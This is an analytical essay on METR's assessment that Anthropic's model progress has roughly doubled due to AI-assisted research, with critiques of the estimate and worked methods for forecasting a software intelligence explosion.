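METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, headcounts and internal surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis.

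The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks is about 2 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3. That range is wider because it covers doubts about the index itself as well as statistical noise.

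METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that guess, without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, and with it Anthropic progressed twice as fast. METR thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Employees said that AI mostly assisted them and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

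METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, computing for experiments, and data, and found none likely to prevent progress over the next twelve months. A bottleneck could still slow progress without preventing it. For example, a shortage of computing for experiments could already be holding Anthropic to half the speed it could otherwise reach. METR had little confidence in its finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

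### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages. Mowshowitz points out that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell which bottleneck came closest to being a problem. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

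Seeing the hidden evidence didn't settle the question for METR either. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and members of METR's team disagreed about it. Anthropic also withheld a few items it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

A second problem is that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on other tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but poor at judging their own research, and an index of checkable tasks would mostly measure engineering skill.

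The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. METR lists this as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic started behind its rivals and that much of its acceleration was catching up. Catching up is easier than leading, because other companies have already shown what works. If Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 was a third faster than the index suggests, the factor of 1.9 drops to about 1.4.

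When METR included models from all developers, it did get 1.4. It gave two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, in which case part of the acceleration at Anthropic isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. This is harder to interpret, because it suggests other companies' scores are a poor comparison.

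METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. Both points are reasonable, but outsiders can't weigh them against the others without the data.

### Which models to count

Even within Anthropic, the estimate depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz concedes that if we look only at public models, there is a case that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. Naam notes that Epoch's index of public models has risen steadily for years. The case for faster progress at Anthropic is stronger if we include its unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these finished training between July and October, but nobody outside the company can test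 them.

Reporting models more often can also make progress look faster on the chart than it is. If a company starts reporting a new model every month instead of every four months, its best score rises sooner after each improvement, even if research goes no faster. Epoch AI dealt with this problem in its own study by drawing a line between successive record-setting models instead of holding the score flat until the next record. Its main conclusions were the same either way.

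The data could also reflect both a one-off jump and a lasting acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways. A large jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no acceleration afterwards, but not against this version. The redrawn chart comes from a forum comment and uses only the scores Anthropic allowed METR to publish. Still, it shows that the published scores are consistent with a lasting acceleration well below 1.9 times.

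Anthropic had already published estimates of its own in system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Mythos Preview, depending on when the faster trend begins | 1.86 to 4.28 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
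| METR, other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, after a one-off jump | 1.63 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The first row comes from Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The row's range is wide because a single exceptional model at the end of a series can fit either a moderate acceleration that began early or a dramatic one that began late. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding newer unreleased models.

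Most of these estimates are well above 1, but they aren't independent, because they use much the same index and many of the same models. A flaw in Anthropic's scores would affect nearly all of them. Together they make some acceleration likely, but they don't show whether the factor is closer to 1.4 or 2.

### Just under two

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous AI, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, progress must be, or Anthropic must expect it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to more computing or other resources.

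Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

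In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had said in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

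She could be right, but METR's figure alone doesn't establish it. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, while METR compares it with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. METR also considers anything from 1.3 to 3 believable, and no one can measure the factor precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's assessment, including where it stands against its policy.

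### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because otherwise they will have ideas they can't test. He counts this extra compute separately and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% instead of 80%.

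He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, although he says that his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact equation:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and computing stays the same, software progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research computing, progress becomes twice as fast as it was originally. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration and computing for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions would attribute 44% to AI.

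Whether this contradicts METR depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But in a software-only explosion, the number of chips is fixed and the company can't buy more, so Tadepalli's lower share is the better guide to that case. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they left open how much AI contributed.

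### Why workers' estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures than METR. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable unreleased model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was about double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. According to Infobae, METR also distinguished between one person working faster and a whole company progressing faster. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. That survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and the framing of its questions might have influenced the answers.

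METR had also found in 2025 that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of that study, a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%.

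A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the programmers thought it had taken 80. They were wrong about whether AI helped at all, but they overestimated their speed by a factor of only about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their productivity by the same factor, the true gain would be about eightfold, not twelvefold. The trial shows that such reports can be wrong, but not that a reported twelvefold gain is really close to zero. The tools were also much weaker in early 2025.

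This kind of trial has since become harder to run. METR (2026) started a second one in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, paying them $50 an hour. By February 2026, it considered the results unreliable because of which people and tasks ended up in the study. Programmers who benefit most from AI have the most to lose if they are randomly assigned to work without it, so they may not take part or may leave out the tasks where AI helps most. The trial would then underestimate the speed-up. METR said the true speed-up could be much higher for the people and tasks the trial missed.

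Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it has its own problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this implied for research, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. In one simple version, where code has a weight of one third in research output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output.

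The assumption about the value of a line of code is doubtful. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is fourfold, and the same calculation gives a gain of 1.6. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

### From twelve times to two

Even if the staff's estimate were accurate, Anthropic's models wouldn't improve 12 times as fast, because more productive researchers would still share a limited amount of computing power and better software is only one source of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year, while better hardware and higher spending together multiply it by 3.75. Faster research doesn't directly speed up the growth from hardware and spending.

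The table combines these figures with Greenblatt's model. It assumes that hardware, spending and research computing keep growing as before, and that overall progress is proportional to how many orders of magnitude effective compute grows each year.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
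| 8 times | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.3 times |

A twelvefold gain per person would therefore fit METR's estimate of about 2 quite well, as would the eightfold gain left after correcting for an error as large as the one in the 2025 trial. METR also considered the surveys and interviews consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. But this agreement is only a weak check, because any productivity gain from about 3 to well above 12 would fit METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The weights in Greenblatt's model are also rough, and the growth rates are for the whole industry rather than for Anthropic.

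### Real research tasks

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks overstate AI's ability to do real research. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on the work AI does inside their companies. The longest tasks AI could complete 80% of the time took people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's time horizon were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

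Part of that gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert on the project can be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce the gaps to about three and four times. Naam's OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible instructions and for faulty tools.

His evidence on growth is harder to explain away. From June to October, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. A constant difference between experts and other programmers can't explain the slower growth. If AI improves quickly on tests but slowly on real research tasks, later research will speed up less than a faster-rising index would lead us to expect.

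AI that can handle only short tasks can still speed up research a lot, as long as people check its work. Suppose a researcher gives AI a task that would take her 16 minutes and that it gets right 80% of the time. She spends three minutes checking the result and does the task herself when it is wrong. On average this takes her 6.2 minutes, so she works about 2.6 times as fast. Without anyone checking, AI would complete a chain of ten such tasks only 11% of the time, so it could be nearly useless as an autonomous researcher.

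### Whether the loop can sustain itself

METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, but an intelligence explosion depends on whether the acceleration keeps causing further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues examine when that would happen in their paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement. A simple model shows what METR's figures imply.

Suppose each improvement in AI helps researchers find q further improvements of the same size before harder ideas use up its benefit. This q is similar to k in Yudkowsky's reactor. If people and growing budgets keep supplying new improvements at a steady rate, the rate of progress after each round of feedback is

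1, then 1 + q, then 1 + q + q², and so on

If q is below 1, the series approaches 1/(1 − q) and progress settles at a faster but steady rate; otherwise, progress keeps accelerating. If research were fully automated and there were enough computing for everyone, q would equal the returns parameter r. While people still do part of the work, q is lower because only part of each improvement adds to research labour.

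METR's estimate of 2 fits both cases. If q is 0.5 and the feedback is almost complete, progress is about twice as fast as before and will stay near that speed. If q is 1 and only the first round is complete, progress is also twice as fast, but it will reach three times the original speed after the next round and four times after the following one. The two cases can't be distinguished from a single measurement, because it doesn't show how many rounds have already taken place.

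The next table gives the values of q that fit METR's range if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Anything else that sped up progress counts as part of the steady supply.

| Acceleration factor | q, if the feedback has run its course | q, if only one round is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.14 |

On METR's central estimate, the loop would need to be about 1.5 to 2.5 times stronger to sustain itself. It is already strong enough only if the factor is near the top of METR's range and the feedback has barely begun. Using Tadepalli's lower share for AI would make every value in the table smaller.

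Before METR's assessment, Naam had calculated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On this scale, that would mean a q of 0.1 to 0.2, which could make progress at most 25% faster. METR's central estimate suggests a considerably stronger loop, but the low end of its range is compatible with Naam's figure. Neither METR's estimate nor this model shows that the loop already sustains itself.

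Still, q could change. It should rise as AI takes over more of the research, because more of each improvement then feeds back into further research. It should fall if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than before, or if researchers can't get enough computing power. A current q of 0.4 would be consistent with METR's conclusion that further progress brought a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

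Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". A simple version of the arithmetic starts from the last year, in which Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace. If every two years' worth of progress doubles the speed, the next two years' worth takes six months, the two after that take three months, and the speed becomes infinite one year from now. This is Yudkowsky's 1996 series with a faster start. It assumes that the speed keeps doubling, which one doubling can't establish, and that there is no minimum time between doublings.

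If the acceleration was instead a one-time gain, Anthropic would make one year's worth of old-pace progress in the next six months, compared with two years' worth if it compounded. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the recent trend is 29 points a year, so scores would rise by about 15 points in the first case and about 29 in the second. Half a year of scores from a few models would be noisy, but a gap that large should be visible. Slower compounding would take longer to recognise. For example, a rise in the acceleration factor from 2 to 2.3 over the next year would stay well inside the range that METR already considers plausible.

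## Turning a list of bottlenecks into a probability forecast

Test scores can't yet distinguish compounding progress from a one-time gain, so a forecaster has to give each some probability. Each bottleneck also has to be given some probability, because nobody knows exactly where any of them lies.

### Four estimates for each limit

For each possible limit, a useful forecast needs four estimates:

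- the chance that it affects progress during the period in question
- the level of progress at which it starts to matter
- how much it slows progress from then on
- how long people or AI would take to remove it or find a way around it

Electricity for training runs is a good example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, estimated that computing for the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before power and other limits held it back. It had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, a rate that would reach the limit after about six years, in 2031.

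That gives the level. The other three numbers here are invented. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the limit matters before 2035, expects growth in training compute to drop to 1.5-fold a year when it does, and thinks companies would need five years to build enough power stations. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, growth in effective training compute falls from 13.5-fold to 4.5-fold a year, or from about 1.1 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. With these numbers, running out of electricity would slow progress by about 40% for five years but wouldn't stop it.

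### How limits combine

Only the lowest ceiling matters, and when the ceilings are uncertain, the lowest is usually lower than their averages suggest. If two ceilings are each equally likely, independently, to be two or ten orders of magnitude away, each is six away on average. But there is a 75% chance that at least one is two away, so the lowest is only four away on average.

Delays add up if one has to end before the next can begin. A company that spends a year building a data centre and then six months training a model takes 18 months in total. If it can collect data while it builds, those two jobs together take only as long as the longer one.

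Bottlenecks are harder to combine, because the result depends on whether steps can happen at the same time and whether one input can replace another. Suppose automated researchers need almost no time to think, experiments take a tenth of the time a whole project takes today, and human approval takes a fifth. If every project needs its experiments and then its approval, it takes three tenths of the old time, so research goes about 3.3 times as fast. If the two can happen at the same time, the project takes only as long as the approval, and research goes five times as fast. It could go even faster if simulations that need no approval can replace some of the experiments.

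A brake can also make a ceiling irrelevant to a forecast. If a brake holds progress to one order of magnitude a year, a ceiling five orders away has no effect on the next three years. Progress would reach that ceiling in one year at Aschenbrenner's rate of five orders a year.

### Three possible ceilings

Suppose a forecaster is considering three ceilings that might lie below superintelligence. There is a 30% chance that a lack of data on hard-to-check work imposes one, a 20% chance that unreliable tests do, and a 20% chance that neural networks can't invent new concepts. These numbers are also only for illustration. The chance that none of the ceilings gets in the way depends on how they are related:

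| Relation between the ceilings | Chance that none lies below superintelligence |
|---|---|
| At most one of them can be real | 30% |
| Independent | 45% |
| They overlap as much as possible | 70% |

The chance of no ceiling depends on how the three possible ceilings, with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 20%, overlap. If they are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of no ceiling. If they are independent, that chance is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45%. If they overlap fully, both 20% ceilings occur only in futures that already have the 30% one, so the chance of no ceiling is 70%.

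How the ceilings are related can matter more than the individual estimates. If the ceilings are independent, raising one of the 20% chances to 30% lowers the result only from 45% to 39%, while the results in the table span 40 percentage points.

A future with either the data ceiling or the testing ceiling would probably have the other too, because data and tests are both poor where nobody can easily tell whether an answer is right. If half the futures with the data ceiling also had the testing ceiling, and the third ceiling stayed independent, the chance that none got in the way would be 52%. Other pairs of limits could partly exclude each other. For example, an algorithm that learns from very little data might need a lot of computing, while one that needs little computing might need a lot of data.

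To estimate when superintelligence might arrive, the forecaster also has to account for the brakes and delays. If half of the futures without a ceiling reach superintelligence within ten years, the chance of superintelligence by then is 15%, 22% or 35%, depending on the row.

### Why averages mislead

In the ten-doublings example, software takes 3.3 years to become a thousand times as efficient in the accelerating case and 75 years in the slowing case. The exponent λ−β is 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so a forecaster who gives them equal odds gets an average exponent of zero. With that exponent, the equation gives ten years, which is wrong in both cases.

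Averaging the times instead gives 39 years, which is no better. The forecast should give a 50% chance of a thousandfold improvement within four years and no additional chance over the following seventy. Someone who used the average exponent would put the chance within four years at zero.

Predictions of how far AI will get have the same problem. After three years, software is 68 times as efficient in the accelerating case and five times as efficient in the slowing case, an average of about 36 times. Calculating the gain from the average exponent instead gives eight times.

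The remedy is to run the model separately for each possible value and combine the results. In practice, forecasters use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws every uncertain number at random from its range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs with a given outcome is the estimate of that outcome's probability.

The result can look quite different with a range of values. If every exponent between −0.5 and 0.5 is equally likely, the median time for the ten doublings is ten years, with a 25% chance of less than 5.2 years and a 25% chance of more than 25 years. The median is now a possible outcome, but it still doesn't show how wide the range is.

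### Obstacles dismissed one at a time

Loosemore and Goertzel replied to eight possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. If each reply had a 90% chance of being right, and the replies were independent, the chance that all eight were right would be 43%, leaving a 57% chance that at least one obstacle was real. If each reply to Aschenbrenner's five bottlenecks had an 85% chance of being right, the same calculation would give a 56% chance that at least one bottleneck was a serious problem.

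The chance of a real obstacle depends on how the replies are related. If all eight of Loosemore and Goertzel's replies are right or wrong together, that chance is only 10%.

Several of the items on these lists would also only slow or delay progress, so a 57% chance that at least one is real might mean a 57% chance of a six-month delay. The forecaster still has to estimate how large each effect would be.

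### Ten steps to 0.4%

The opposite mistake is to treat success as a long series of steps and multiply their probabilities until the result is close to zero. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, wrote the paper for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

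They gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
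| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The first three steps alone bring the odds down to 3.8%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each would give only 11%. They say the method could be unfair if it overlooked other routes to the same goal or failed to adjust each probability for the success of earlier steps. They believe they avoided both errors. For example, they raised the risk of war because a country might attack a rival that was about to have AGI.

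The adjustment is hard to get right. Suppose ten steps all depend on whether AI is easy or hard to develop, with even odds of each. If it is easy, every step has a 90% chance. If it is hard, every step has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance on its own, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The actual chance that all ten steps succeed is 17%, nearly all of it from the easy case. To get that by multiplying, a forecaster would have to use 60% for the first step, 75% for the second, 84% for the third, 88% for the fourth and almost 90% for the rest, because each success makes it more likely that AI is easy to develop. Few people would intuitively raise their estimates that fast.

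The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related objection in an online discussion with Sanders. He thought the paper required success on every factor separately, when a big success on one could make up for a disappointment on another. Better algorithms, for example, could reduce the need for chips. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above its average by requiring every number to be above its own average. If the numbers are independent and each is distributed symmetrically around its average, the true chance is one half, but this method gives one in 32.

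Sanders replied that the running-cost estimate already covered a wide range of computing needs, and that the probabilities were conditional. That answers part of the objection, since the 16% allows for algorithms much more efficient than the brain. But the paper still treats most of the other factors as tests that AI either passes or fails.

The problem is clearest with wars and pandemics. The paper's figure for war is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043, so it depends on how early AGI would otherwise arrive. A five-year delay would push AGI past 2043 if it would otherwise have arrived in 2040, but not if it would have arrived in 2035. Sanders agreed that such events would matter much less if AGI came early. It would be clearer to estimate the arrival date first and then add the delays. Christiano also pointed out that a forecast that lists things that could slow progress should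 also list things that could speed it up.

The biggest omission from such a list would be AI research done by AI. Christiano thought automating research would radically shorten the wait, and Sanders said the speed of self-improvement was probably their main disagreement. The paper gives 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100, and Sanders guessed, without much thought, about 3% by 2053. If progress became ten times as fast in 2035, the progress otherwise expected by 2100 would arrive by the middle of 2041. Chip factories and robots would probably speed up less, but the paper's estimates still require great confidence that no such acceleration will happen.

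### Which steps can be checked

All ten steps run until 2043, so none has failed for good. There is already useful evidence on two of them.

The strictest step is the cost of $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. That seems reasonable, since Ho and colleagues found that chip efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which would give about a 47-fold improvement. Their estimate of the computing needed, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second for the brain, is more doubtful. Forethought's figure of 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime of learning works out at about 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years, at least 100,000 times less. Sanders said in the discussion that lowering his and Allyn-Feuer's estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this step's probability.

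Prices have also fallen very fast. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. At Aschenbrenner's rough rate of 100 tokens a minute for human thought, an hour of that model's output costs about a fortieth of a cent. A system could cost 100,000 times as much and still meet the target. That model couldn't replace a human worker, and one that could might need far more tokens for the same job, so the step isn't complete, but the fall in prices makes 16% look low.

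Chip production is the other step with useful evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. That gives some support to the 46%, though growth that fast can't last until 2043 without enormous investment.

Raising the cost step from 16% to 80% would only increase the total from 0.4% to 2%. The remaining gap between the paper and its critics comes mostly from how the paper combines the steps. The paper's definition is also much stricter than an intelligence explosion requires, because AI could take over AI research without robots and without being cheap enough to replace most workers.

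People can make the reverse mistake with routes to success, overestimating the chance that at least one will work by assuming they are independent. If the four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe were independent and each had a 20% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. If all four depended on the same unsolved problem, that chance could be as low as 20%.

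### Simulations of a software explosion

Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, puts probability distributions on three important numbers and draws from them at random in a simulation: how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, the returns parameter r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

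These results fall between a fizzle and Aschenbrenner's forecast, but they depend on the ranges the authors chose. A much wider range for the distance to the limits would make really dramatic explosions more likely, as one author agreed. If the range also extended further down, early stalls would become more likely too.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a longer period, from present-day AI to superintelligence. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. After that, progress in the model depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Coding matters less and less because limited computing for experiments slows research.

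Whether progress then accelerates without extra computing power depends on three inputs:

- how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one
- how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find

Together these determine whether each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes more or less time than the one before. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first took a year, five would take 7.4 years. In the group's previous model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so five would take 2.8 years. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the previous model.

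Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out:

| Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the three-year figure mainly because AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This 17-point adjustment is a judgement, and it is as large as many of the differences people argue about.

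The simulations also show that progress can be fast even if the feedback loop doesn't accelerate on its own. Superintelligence arrives within three years in 43% of runs, but successive doublings get faster in only 38%. So in at least 5% of runs, it arrives that soon without self-sustaining acceleration, because the supply of computing keeps growing and better coding helps a little.

### When the model itself may be wrong

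A simulation can account for uncertainty in its numbers, but not for errors in its equations. When AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model, the estimated date for a superhuman coder became about five years later. About two of those years came from giving early AI automation a smaller effect on research, partly because the old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Adding computing for experiments to the model accounted for another year. Better modelling changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did. The new model gives only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the date for which the old model gave 50%.

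Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the model with Lifland, calls it the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but trusts it less to predict how fast the explosion would go than when it might start. He thinks that, at this stage, disagreements about how to model the explosion matter more than evidence about particular numbers. Scott Alexander shares this uncertainty in *My AI Opinions* (2026), where he calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his own forecast and says that even AI Futures Project has "low confidence" in its modelling of the process.

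Alexander still makes a forecast, with a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within a year of reaching that point, 50% within four years and 75% within ten.

These ranges are much more informative than a single date, but they don't give the probability that both stages will go quickly. The chance of getting such AI by 2027 and passing the geniuses within another year is about 6% if the stages are independent, and 25% if the same futures are fast in both. In AI Futures Project's simulations, an early start tends to go with a fast explosion. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because a later start would give companies more time to accumulate chips, which could make the explosion faster.

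Forecasters can allow for doubts about the equations by dividing the forecast among several models. A 2021 report for Open Philanthropy did this for the date of AGI. It gave 30% of the initial weight to a model based on years of effort, 30% to one based on the amount of research, 30% to one based on computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. It then adjusted these weights according to how well each model fitted the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%. The method is still useful, but the numbers are now mostly of historical interest because the report deliberately ignored evidence about how close AI was to AGI.

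The report also modeled AGI as several goals that researchers must all achieve. This lowered the odds of AGI in the first few decades of AI research but made little difference to the estimate for 2036, because the model allowed that some of the goals might already have been met. So a forecast can require many steps without giving AGI a tiny probability.

Someone forecasting an intelligence explosion might give 60% weight to AI Futures Project's model, 30% to a model in which limited computing for experiments slows progress much more, and 10% to a ceiling below superintelligence. If the first model gives a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding, the second gives 10%, and the ceiling rules it out, the combined chance is 29%. The weights should change as evidence comes in. If two models start with equal weights and a new result is three times as likely under one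 as under the other, their weights should become 75% and 25%. The Lindy rule could also get some weight, though it doesn't distinguish a stall from a speed-up.

### Fast progress without an explosion

Most arguments about an intelligence explosion are about whether AI progress will run away or plateau. A third possibility is that the software feedback loop dies out and computing power becomes scarce, but progress is still extremely fast by historical standards.

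*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* works this out for science and technology in general. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times as efficient each year and the computing available for it grows 2.5-fold. AI effort is small at first, but once it matches the human total, overall effort grows at close to AI's rate.

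The paper's conservative scenario starts at that point, with power limits having stopped the growth of training runs and no software feedback loop. Each year, algorithms improve 2.5-fold and the computing available to run AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The paper calculates that a century of technological progress in ten years requires about 600 times the research effort, after allowing for duplicated work and harder ideas. It then adds a factor of about ten for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and rounds up to 10,000.

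The scenario's rate of algorithmic improvement may be too high, since work by Gundlach's team suggests that much of the past improvement depended on bigger training runs. The next table shows the results with slower improvement.

| Improvement in algorithms | Growth in research effort per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year, as in the paper | 5-fold | about 10 million |
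| 1.5-fold a year, the rate at small scale | 3-fold | about 59,000 |
| None | 2-fold | about 1,000 |

Even the middle row exceeds 10,000. With no improvement in algorithms, effort still grows more than 600-fold, but this is not enough to cover the allowance for experiments.

That allowance is the weakest part of the argument. If laboratory equipment and researchers had equal weights and σ were 0.83, unlimited AI labour would increase effective research effort at most 32-fold without more equipment. A 600-fold increase would also require about 19 times as much equipment after ten years, or growth of 34% a year. If σ were 0.5, it would require 300 times as much. The paper's response is that AI would design far better experiments, and that more people would move into running them until robots took over.

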